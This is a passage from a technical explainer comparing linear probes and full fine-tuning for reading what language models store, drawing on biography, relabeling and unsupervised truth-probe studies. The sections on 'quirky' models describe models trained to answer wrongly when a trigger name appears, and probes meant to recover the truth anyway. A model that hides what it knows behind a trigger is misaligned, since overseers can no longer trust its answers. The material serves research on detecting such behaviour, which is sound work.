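A network can store information that neither method extracts. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a language model that could recite 100,000 biographies almost perfectly. But given only a person's name, neither full fine-tuning nor a nearly linear probe could extract most of the facts from it. The score from full fine-tuning is therefore not an upper bound on what the weights contain, even though fine-tuning can adjust every weight.

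### The biography experiment

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the first five independently at random from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 companies. The work city was always the location of the employer's headquarters.

Each person had one biography of six sentences, one for each attribute, always in the same order. The first sentence gave the full name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and the other five used a pronoun. Each attribute had about 50 templates, so the wording varied somewhat between people.

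They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on only these biographies, for 540 passes. By the end, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when given the biography up to that point. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same six questions about the other half.

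After full fine-tuning with the best of several learning rates and weight decay strengths, the model answered almost every question about the people in the training half and almost none about the rest. A model with 682 million parameters, which had seen each biography 1,350 times, also failed to answer questions about people outside the training half.

Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters worked slightly better, averaging 9.7% accuracy on the held-out people. Accuracy on birth dates was 33%, so the other five attributes must have averaged about 5%. Always answering "New York" for the work city and guessing the rest at random would average about 3% on those five.

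Allen-Zhu and Li then used five biographies of each person, with different wording and shuffled sentences. Accuracy on held-out people rose from 9.7% to 96.6% with the same facts, architecture and low-rank fine-tuning.

### Why test on people left out of fine-tuning?

Knowing one person's university doesn't help predict another's, because the attributes are independent. The fine-tuning labels therefore can't supply the held-out answers, as with statements about new cities, and any accuracy above chance must come from the biographies. The test would be much weaker if it used new questions about the same people, since the model could have learned those answers during fine-tuning.

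A low score on held-out people is harder to interpret, because a network that had never seen the biographies would score just as low. Excess description length wouldn't distinguish the two networks either, because it measures only the generalizable information absorbed in fine-tuning. We know the facts are in the weights only from the model's ability to complete the biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li consider it unlikely that fine-tuning failed mainly because it erased the facts before the test, since low-rank adapters change the model much less and barely helped. When they mixed everyone's biographies with questions about half of the people from the start of training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%. So the architecture can store these facts in an extractable form, even from one biography per person, but whether it does depends on what else the network is learning at the time.

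### Stored under the wrong cue

Allen-Zhu and Li used position-based probing to find where the facts were. They ran each biography through the pretrained model and recorded the last layer's vector at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. At every position, they trained a classifier to predict the attributes still to come, which shows how early in the text each attribute can be read from the vector.

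The probe is nearly linear. Its classifier is linear and the network's layers stay frozen, but training also fits a rank-2 change to the embedding table, which turns tokens into the vectors that enter the first layer. This adds about 102,000 trainable parameters. Because the probe is more flexible than a purely linear one, a high score is slightly weaker evidence of a linear representation, and a low score is stronger evidence against one.

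With one fixed biography per person, the probe correctly predicted the employer's first token only about 2% of the time after the name, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common token. Accuracy stayed about this low through the birth date, birth city and university, then jumped to 99.5% just before the employer.

The training task explains this pattern. By the time the model has to predict the employer, it has read four other attributes. There are 13.4 million combinations of birth date and birth city, so these two alone nearly always identify one person among 100,000. The model can therefore learn to look up the employer from the earlier attributes without connecting it directly to the name. A question gives only the name, so it lacks the attributes needed for this lookup. Birth date is the exception because it comes right after the name in every biography, and fine-tuning extracted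 it best.

Shuffling the sentences makes the earlier attributes an unreliable cue, since any of them may be missing when the model has to predict the employer, while the name is always present. The table compares average accuracy on all six questions after low-rank fine-tuning with the probe's accuracy for the employer before any attribute appears.

| Biographies per person | Questions about held-out people | Employer, from the first position |
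|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| One, shuffled order | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five, same wording, shuffled order | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The two columns don't match exactly, partly because the second covers only one attribute. With a single shuffled biography, about a sixth of the texts mention the employer first, which probably accounts for most of the 21.4%. With five reworded biographies in a fixed order, attributes near the start were easier to read from the first position than the employer was, which helps explain why the average reached 41%.

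Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a similar probe on the last layer with only a person's full name as input, which matches the questions more closely. Across the sets of biographies, this probe's accuracy closely tracked accuracy after fine-tuning. Both methods could extract an attribute when the model had tied it to the name, but failed when the model had tied it to other parts of the biography.

The way the model stores one person's facts can depend on its training data about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added five reworded and shuffled biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Web text describes many people in varied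 ways, so a model trained on it may store even a rarely mentioned person's facts in an extractable form.

The cue that retrieves stored information can be a rearrangement of the weights instead of text. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recalls 400 biographies when its weights are rearranged with a secret key. Without the key, full fine-tuning on half of the biographies left accuracy on the other half at zero.

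### Does rote learning always hide facts?

Models can memorise facts by rote in a form that fine-tuning extracts easily, so rote learning alone does not explain the failure. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless token and the answer. They used 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother, and trained the model on each fact 20 times. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on ordinary questions about 50 of the facts for each relation, using a single wording. Accuracy on the facts left out of fine-tuning reached 76%, compared with an average accuracy of 36% before fine-tuning.

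For one relation, eight passes of fine-tuning on a single fact were enough to reach about 75% on new wordings of the question. More repetition during memorisation also improved the result, though one would expect it to worsen the result if rote learning were the obstacle.

Here the answer came right after the name and the token, so the model had no other attributes to use as cues. Fine-tuning only had to teach it that an ordinary question means the same as the token. Unlike the GPT-2 model in the biography experiment, this model had also been pretrained on ordinary text, which may have helped it make the connection.

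*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves when this kind of transfer works in a simplified model. The pretraining sentences contain a subject, a relation phrase such as "was born in" and an answer. The model stores each fact under the phrases that appeared with it, and fine-tuning trains it to activate those phrases' features when it sees the question format. Fine-tuning has to cover enough of the phrases, but not every fact.

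A simple count shows what coverage requires. Suppose there are *M* phrases, each fact appears with *K* of them chosen at random, and fine-tuning uses *N* facts. The probability that a given phrase appears with none of the *N* facts is

(1 − *K*/*M*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*NK*/*M*)

With 1,000 phrases and 1,000 facts, this is 37% if each fact appears with one phrase and 0.7% if it appears with five. Xu and Chen likewise prove that extraction fails when *NK* is not much larger than *M* and succeeds with an exponentially small error when coverage is good. The theory covers both full and low-rank fine-tuning.

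Poor coverage can't explain the failure in the biography experiment, though. Each attribute had only about 50 templates, and fine-tuning used 50,000 people, so it covered every template many times. Fine-tuning failed there because the model relied on other attributes, which Xu and Chen's sentences don't contain. Facts can therefore become inaccessible to fine-tuning in at least two ways.

### Wrong cues in large models

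Much larger models also store facts that they can't recall when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original article up to where the fact appears, and as known if the model could usually answer all four of their questions about it. Two questions asked for the answer in the article, and two reversed the question and asked for the subject.

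GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 25–33% of facts without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer). With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, possibly because the reasoning supplies some of the missing context.

The definitions account for part of this gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two completion tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. The original context may also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. But the definitions alone don't explain why rarity affected the two measures so differently. The strongest models encoded rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but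 the difference in recall was often more than 25 points.

Calderon and colleagues didn't fine-tune or probe these models, so we don't know whether either method would have extracted the missing facts. But their results show that a large model's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that it lacks the fact.

### Paris is a crab

Knowing a fact well enough to answer questions about it doesn't guarantee that a model can build on it either. In October 2026, Mehri and Schütze tested this by giving arbitrary new labels to relations that models already knew. Take the relation between places and continents, and randomly assign "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia. Paris is then a crab, and Tokyo is a zebra. If *e*(*u*) is the original answer for subject *u*, and π is the random assignment of labels, the new relation is

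*u* → π(*e*(*u*))

They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the new labels for some of the places, without mentioning continents or the rule. They then tested whether the model gave the right animal for places left out of fine-tuning, such as Munich. The prompts described a novel in which each place has an emblem showing an animal, so that the model wouldn't be trained on false statements about the world. They used four wordings of the prompt in training and a fifth in the test.

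The animals were arbitrary, so the model couldn't have learned before fine-tuning that Munich is a crab. It could get Munich right only by using something it already represented about the place. Like the biography experiment, this is a test on held-out individuals, but it uses real facts and ordinary pretrained models.

Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations on each of their eleven models. The relations ranged from where a company has its headquarters to which of five bands a town's population falls into. Each relation had at least five possible answers, with at least four subjects per answer for fine-tuning and one for testing.

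### Predicting generalization with a probe

Before fine-tuning, a linear probe was trained to predict the original answer from the pretrained model's vector for the subject. For the prompt "Paris is located in", the probe's input is the vector at "Paris". In a model that reads from left to right, this vector can't depend on the words that follow, so the probe has to predict the continent from the name alone. The biography experiment also depended on whether the answer could be predicted from the name alone.

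The probe uses the 16-number compression and repeated data splits described earlier, and the held-out subjects are not used to fit it or choose its layer. Mehri and Schütze subtract the score for always giving the most common answer and call the result pre-linearity.

Relabeling European and Asian places as "crabs" and "zebras" doesn't change the weights or accuracy of a linear probe that separates them. The study therefore compares a linear probe with full fine-tuning on essentially the same variable, although the prompts differ.

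Pre-linearity strongly predicted which relations would generalize. Within each model, its correlation with accuracy on held-out subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92 across the 70 relations.

Both scores could be high for some simpler reason, so Mehri and Schütze controlled for four properties of each relation:

- the pretrained model's accuracy on the original relation, which they call recall
- the number of possible answers
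- the number of subjects used for fine-tuning
- how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text

They removed the part of each score that these properties could predict and correlated what was left. The correlation remained between 0.70 and 0.82. It also hardly changed when they replaced the animals with labels from 13 other categories or repeated the experiment with new random assignments and seeds.

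A model that can recall that Munich is in Europe could in principle retrieve "Europe" first and then translate it into "crab", even if no linear probe could extract the continent from the vector for Munich. If fine-tuning usually produced this two-step solution, recall should predict generalization at least as well as the probe does.

| Predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects | Correlation | After controlling for the other predictor |
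|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Recall still has some predictive value of its own, so models may sometimes use the two-step solution. But fine-tuning seems to rely mainly on what is already linearly readable, even though it can change every weight. Accuracy on the training labels was perfect throughout, so it couldn't have distinguished the relations that generalize from those that don't.

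### What the wrong answers reveal

A wrong label can show what information the fine-tuned model used. If "zebra" is the label for Asia, a model that labels Munich "zebra" has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong labels back into the answers they stood for. They then checked whether each answer matched one of the probe's top three answers for that subject, one of the pretrained model's top three, or the prediction of one of several other candidate explanations. When several explanations predicted the same error, Mehri and Schütze split the credit equally among them.

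Some matches will happen by chance, particularly if a model gives one wrong label very often. As a baseline, they shuffled each fine-tuned model's wrong answers among its errors, which preserves how often each wrong answer appears but breaks the connection between the answers and particular subjects.

| Source of the predicted answers | Share of errors | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, top three | 21.5% | 8.8% |
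| Pretrained model's recall, top three | 11.5% | 7.3% |

The probe accounts for 12.7 percentage points more of the errors than the shuffled baseline does, and recall for only 4.2 points more. This adds to the evidence from the correlations because it concerns individual subjects rather than whole relations. A generally difficult relation might lower the scores of both the probe and the fine-tuned model, but that wouldn't explain why the two tend to make the same mistake about Munich. Still, more than three quarters of the errors aren't credited to the probe, so its ranking is far from a complete account of what fine-tuning learns.

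### Active and inert facts

Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if it supports generalization beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but doesn't generalize from it in a given task. Suppose a model knows which continent Paris and Munich are in, and is then taught labels for Paris and other places that depend on their continent, such as "Paris is a crab." If it then labels Munich correctly, the continent facts are active for this task. If it learns the labels it was given but gets Munich wrong, the facts are inert for this task, though they could still be active in another.

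Inert facts differ from the inaccessible facts in the biography experiment, where the GPT-2 model couldn't give someone's employer when asked, even after fine-tuning on similar questions. A model can give an inert fact when asked, but doesn't use it when fine-tuned to learn something new. In both cases, the model's failure to generalize from its training labels doesn't show that it lacks the underlying fact.

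The results also suggest that running a linear probe before fine-tuning can help predict whether the fine-tuned model will generalize. If the probe can recover a property from the pretrained vectors, fine-tuning on a modest number of labels will probably generalize to new subjects. Otherwise, the model may learn the training labels perfectly and still fail on new subjects, even if it can output the underlying facts.

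This predicts which relations will do better but doesn't limit how well they can do, because the correlation would be just as high if fine-tuning beat the probe by ten points on every relation. The evidence comes only from factual relations in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the prediction may not hold for other variables or larger training sets. With masked autoencoders trained on a million labels, the two scores seemed largely uncorrelated.

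### Is the representation the cause?

Correlations can't show that a linear representation causes fine-tuning to generalize, because some other property of how a model learned a relation might produce both. Testing for a cause requires changing the representation.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did this with small transformers trained on statements about 5,175 cities. The statements gave geometric relations, such as the distance between two cities, but never their coordinates. They pretrained 278 models that differed only in initial weights and data order, then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the main test combined the two groups.

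The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. On new questions of the kind used in training, median accuracy was 89%, and models that failed on mixed questions often did as well as those that succeeded.

They then took two poorly generalizing models and pulled their layer-5 vectors towards those of one of the best models, before and during fine-tuning. The two models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs, its accuracy stayed at about 7%. In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the model's vectors raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while adding coordinates shuffled between cities gave no improvement. The geometry of the representation therefore affects how fine-tuning generalizes, at least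 in this artificial world.

Yang and Park found a similar effect in Pythia-160M, an ordinary language model, on questions that require combining two facts about invented people. Accuracy was 22% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40% when they pulled a deep layer's vectors towards those of a better model. Pulling the vectors towards the model's own original ones gave 26%, so most of the gain came from the better model's representation rather than from limiting how far the vectors could move.

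These experiments support a causal role for the representation, but not specifically for linear readability. Yang and Park couldn't identify which property of a good representation improves generalization. When they ranked the 278 models by a linear probe taken before fine-tuning, the top tenth contained 7 of the 15 that generalized best. A random tenth would contain one or two, so the probe was informative, but selecting the top tenth would still have missed more than half of the best models.

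## How are the two scores used to judge whether a variable is extractable?

Researchers often use linear probes and full fine-tuning to judge methods that try to read a variable from a network with no labels, or with labels that contain many mistakes. They train a probe or fine-tune the network on correct labels, and call the resulting accuracy the ceiling. For example, an accuracy of 75% is impressive if the ceiling is 77%, but poor if it is 95%. If a method comes close to the ceiling, researchers conclude that the variable is extractable without correct labels.

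### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues turned this comparison into a single number for their weak-to-strong experiments, in which a large model trains on a smaller model's labels:

performance gap recovered = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "method" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's score after fine-tuning on correct labels. The result is 0 if the large model does no better than the small model, and 1 if it does as well as it does with correct labels.

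How well a method appears to work can depend on which score is used as the ceiling. With correct labels, the large model averaged 72% with a linear probe and 82% with full fine-tuning, as described earlier. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 62% and the method scores 70%. The method recovers 80% of the gap (8 of 10 points) if the probe is the ceiling, but 40% (8 of 20 points) if the fine-tuned model is. A method that scored 77% would recover 150% of the gap to the probe.

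The better ceiling depends on the question. The probe is better for judging whether a method found a good direction in the frozen activations, and the fine-tuned model is better for measuring how far the method falls short of what training on correct labels could achieve. Burns and colleagues chose the fine-tuned model, which they intuitively equate with "everything the strong model knows". Its score overstates what the original model had stored if the model also learned something from the correct labels, and understates it if fine-tuning failed to extract some of what was there.

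By this measure, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks, but usually only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, changing the training loss to reinforce the student's own confident predictions raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The ceiling model should get the same advantages as the method being tested. In one experiment on ChatGPT replies, Burns and colleagues first trained the large model on the text of the replies, without the ratings. This also helped models trained on correct ratings, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same training. Comparing the improved method with the old ceiling would have exaggerated the share recovered.

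Full fine-tuning doesn't always give the highest ceiling. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models to 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. One of their methods, the shift adapter, learns a single vector per layer and adds it to the activations for every input. The models averaged 62.0% before adaptation, 71.8% after full fine-tuning, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the shift adapter. If full fine-tuning is the ceiling, the shift adapter recovers 129% of the gap between the unadapted score and the ceiling.

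The shift is the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two inputs must come from the frozen network. The result suggests the models could already do most of what these tasks required. But shift adapters learned an arbitrary letter cipher and a lookup table just as well as LoRA did, so even a constant vector can store something new. Gröger and colleagues count an ability as already present only if the shift also works on inputs left out of training.

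### Truth probes without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known method to use a linear probe as its ceiling. CCS is designed to find truth without labels. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", so exactly one is true. The network computes a vector for each text. CCS then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from the "Yes" text's vector and the average "No" vector from the "No" text's vector, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.

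A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term is small only if the probe assigns at least one answer a probability near zero. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers tried both and kept the more accurate one.

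They tested the method on ten datasets. The averages below are for five models, because a sixth had trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Correct labels? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | no | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that each option wins half the time | no | 67.2% |
| CCS | no | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same pairs of vectors | yes | 83.7% |

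On average, CCS recovers 24% of the gap between the weak baseline and the ceiling if the adjusted answers are the baseline, and 40% if the unadjusted answers are. Results vary widely between models. Measured from the adjusted answers, CCS recovers 49% of the gap for T5 but does slightly worse than the baseline for RoBERTa.

The logistic regression shows that much of the information about the answers was linearly readable. CCS scored 12.5 points lower because it failed to find a direction that exists, so the gap isn't evidence that the networks lacked the information. The regression's score may be too low a ceiling, since it had at most 600 labelled questions from each dataset. The comparison also doesn't include a fine-tuned score, so it doesn't show how much more the models could have learned to answer.

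CCS seemed most promising when the model's own answers were unreliable. When Burns, Ye and colleagues began prompts with several wrongly answered questions, the adjusted accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 83.8% on these prompts and 82.1% on ordinary ones.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that the loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as containing the letter "q", *p*⁺ could be 1 and *p*⁻ could be 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss would then be zero, because the probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. A real probe may not be able to produce exactly these values, but the loss alone still doesn't favour truth over other properties.

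They then showed that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to prompts about film reviews for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS fell to 50% accuracy on whether the reviews were positive, and many of its runs detected the added word perfectly. A plot of the activations still showed some grouping by sentiment, but much clearer grouping by the added word. So an unsupervised probe can score at chance on a variable that the network represents.

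Later attempts have not solved the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the pairs of activations and normalises each group separately, to try to remove distracting features before the search. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this method in a smaller set of experiments and tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Changing the solution's tense usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' answers matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

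### Quirky models

CCS is useful mainly if a probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The training label was correct if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but followed a systematic mistake if "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob's labels mark a sum as true when its first digit is one too high. Given 45 + 31 = 86, the model should therefore answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

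They trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could succeed by detecting either. The two differed on Bob's prompts, so the test showed which one the probe had learned to detect.

A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not hard ones. The ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor was a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. The table gives the share of the AUROC gap between the floor and the ceiling that each method recovered.

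| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of answers | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | 81% | 68% |
| Difference between average vectors, prompt alone | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

In the harder test, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts scored about 0.86, close to the ceiling. The correct answers were therefore still linearly readable when the model was giving wrong ones, and most of the best probe's shortfall came from transferring it between kinds of prompt.

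CCS needs no labels, so it could in principle avoid this transfer by training on every prompt. But when Mallen and colleagues did this, the share it recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%.

The result depends heavily on which layer is probed. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. A validation set of Alice's prompts can't reveal the switch, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC margin above 0.5 on those prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, they use the first layer that scores at least 0.88.

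The share of the gap recovered becomes unreliable when the ceiling is close to the floor. On a dataset about capital cities, the floor was an AUROC of 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93. The method that performed best overall scored only about 0.04 below the floor, but this meant it recovered −103% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROCs over datasets before computing the share. It would be sensible for any study to report the raw scores as well.

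How the models learned their quirk also affected the result. The main experiments used LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the share the best probe recovered in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (for all the models except the largest). Varying the prompts' wording had little effect on the best probe for Mistral 7B but reduced CCS's result from 67% to about zero.

Recent work such as *MechELK* (2026) still uses quirky models as a benchmark. These models may make the task look easier than it would be in others. Alice's prompts required each model to keep track of the correct answer, and the same training run taught it both characters. Mallen and colleagues also describe a case they did not test, in which a model never relies on the truth but happens to be right on every question people can check. A probe trained on those questions might find whatever the model relies on instead.

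### Predicting the properties of materials

Applied studies often compare a probe directly with a fine-tuned model. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune language models to predict a material's properties from its chemical formula and output the values as text. They then trained probes to predict the same values from the activations of three of the fine-tuned models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

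For the bandgap, which largely determines how well a material conducts electricity, probes on intermediate layers were at least as accurate as the models' written answers. This was true for both a linear probe and small neural networks. For the dielectric constant, which describes how a material responds to an electric field, the probes' error was 6 to 7, compared with about 2.3 for the written answers.

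The bandgap result shows that a linear probe can recover more information from a fine-tuned model than the model's output contains, so the output is not an upper bound on what the probe can extract. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the loss to writing the number as text. By contrast, they conclude that the dielectric constant cannot be extracted from the activations alone.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the model computes its written answer from activations too. The probes read only the vector at the end of the prompt, while the model writes its number over several tokens and computes new vectors for each one. Most of the error also came from unusual materials. For materials within half a standard deviation of the average, the probes' error was 0.9 to 1.6 times that of the written answers, depending on the model. For those within three standard deviations, the ratio was 2.4 to 3.8.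 The dataset had only 4,870 materials and a long tail of high values, so the probes may have fitted the tail badly. However, Venugopal and colleagues found that giving the bandgap probes similarly sparse data didn't worsen their performance.

The probes were run on models that had already been fine-tuned, so neither result shows what the models represented before fine-tuning. Showing that would require a third score, from the same probes on the original models.

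### A procedure

The two scores are much more useful as part of a series that starts with the weakest reader and ends with the strongest:

1. Fit a linear probe at every layer, and choose the layer on validation data. Fit it again with shuffled or fixed random labels, and on a copy of the network with random weights.
2. Train a probe with one small hidden layer on the same vectors, with the same controls.
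3. Retrain the last one or two layers and keep the earlier ones frozen. Then repeat this with random weights in the frozen layers.
4. Fine-tune every weight with several numbers of labels, such as 30, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Use several random seeds and learning rates, and include a run with shuffled labels.
5. Train the same architecture from random weights with each of those numbers of labels, using settings that suit training from scratch.
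6. Score every reader on a shifted test set, such as negated statements, a different source of text or individuals left out of training.

Following the steps in this order saves work, because a linear probe that passes its controls and the shifted test is enough to show that the variable is extractable. The later steps matter most when the probe's score is low.

If the first step gives a low score, the training prompts are the first thing to check. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) trained probes to read a digit from language models' activations on arithmetic word problems, where guessing is right 10% of the time. With one prompt for each of 45,249 questions, the probes scored 23–29% in three layers of Qwen2.5-7B and 31% in another model, Ouro-2.6B. Probes trained on minimal pairs, which are nearly identical prompts, scored far higher on the same test questions. The last doubling of the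 single-prompt data added less than one percentage point. Even with tens of thousands of correct labels, a probe's score can therefore be far below the highest score a probe could reach.

Training with different amounts of labelled data can show how much of it pretraining replaces. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compared pretrained vision models on recognising infrastructure in satellite images. When it cut the labels to 30%, the fine-tuned DINOv3 model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, fell only from 0.579 to 0.525. Four fine-tuned models scored higher with 30% of the labels than a supervised baseline did with all of them (0.392).

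For stored facts, sampling many answers from the model before fine-tuning it is also useful. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) did this for the identifiers of biological terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions. It counted an identifier as latent knowledge if it appeared in any of a varied set of samples for its term. After fine-tuning on other terms, the model correctly gave almost none of the 338 identifiers that were not used in fine-tuning and had never appeared in the samples, but a much larger share of the 40 that had appeared.

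### What each pattern of scores permits

In the table below, "high" and "low" are relative to the controls as well as to chance.

| Pattern of scores | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Linear probe high, also on the shifted test; random weights low | The variable is linearly extractable, and pretraining made it so |
| Linear probe high; random weights equally high | The variable is linearly extractable, but there is no sign that pretraining contributed |
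| Linear probe low; small nonlinear probe high | The frozen vectors contain the variable, or the ingredients for a short computation of it |
| Both probes low; partial fine-tuning high, and much lower on random frozen layers | Pretraining gave the frozen layers useful information, but the retrained layers may have learned to compute the variable |
| Both probes low; full fine-tuning high with few labels; from-scratch baseline low | Pretraining made the variable easy to extract or to learn |
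| Both probes low; full fine-tuning high only with many labels; from-scratch baseline nearly as high | The labels can account for the score, so it says little about the pretrained network |
| Linear probe above full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning overfitted, was badly tuned or damaged the features, and the probe's score is the better evidence |
| Any reader high on familiar inputs, low on the shifted test | The reader probably learned something that merely goes with the variable in the training data |
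| Every reader low | These readers can't extract the variable with these labels, but the network may still store it |

None of these conclusions says that the network uses the variable, which only an intervention on its activations can test.

### The same two scores, opposite verdicts

Two hypothetical cases show why the probe and fine-tuning scores are not enough by themselves. In the first, the variable is whether a person named in a sentence was born before 1900. In the second, it is whether an invented serial number satisfies a company's checking rule. Each test set has 1,000 people or serial numbers that don't appear in training, and half of the answers are "yes".

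| | Born before 1900 | Valid serial number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 10,000 labels | 71% | 71% |
| Full fine-tuning, 10,000 labels | 92% | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 labels | 88% | 58% |
| From scratch, 100 labels | 60% | 55% |
| From scratch, 10,000 labels | 64% | 90% |

On their own, the first two rows could suggest a nonlinear representation in both cases, but the other rows support that reading much better for the birth dates. With a hundred labels, the pretrained network reaches 88% on people it wasn't trained on, while the from-scratch network, which can use only clues such as old-fashioned first names, stays near 60%. The labels can't have supplied these people's birth dates, so the information must have come from pretraining.

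For the serial numbers, 100 labels barely help. With 10,000 labels, the pretrained network reaches 92% and an untrained network reaches 90%, a difference that could be chance because its standard error is about 1.3 points. These results suggest that the labels taught the rule. The pretrained network might already have computed the rule in some form that fine-tuning was slow to find, but its 92% score isn't evidence of that.

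The birth-date result shows that the network stored the information, but not where. If a small nonlinear probe also reached about 88%, the frozen vectors would contain the birth dates in a nonlinear form. If it stayed at 71%, fine-tuning may have taught the network to retrieve birth dates from its weights, which the pretrained network didn't do for these sentences.

The difference also affects evaluations that use these scores as ceilings. Suppose a weak baseline scores 60% on both variables and an unsupervised method scores 68%. With the fine-tuned model as the ceiling, the method recovers 8 of 32 points, or 25%, on both. For the birth dates, this suggests that the method missed most of what the network had stored. For the serial numbers, most of the gap may be knowledge that the labels added, which the method could not have recovered. With the probe as the ceiling for the serial numbers,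 the method recovers 8 of 11 points, or 73%.

### When nobody has the correct labels

Both ceilings require correct labels for training and testing. People most want to extract information from a network when they don't have that information themselves, and then they don't have these labels either. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and use correct labels only to evaluate their methods.

Using the best available human labels instead can reverse the ranking of two readers. Suppose the judges are wrong about 100 of 1,000 questions, always for the same reason. A reader that always gives the correct answer scores 90% against their labels, while one that correctly predicts the judges' answers scores 100%. The higher score becomes the ceiling, and the reader that is always correct appears to fall short of it.

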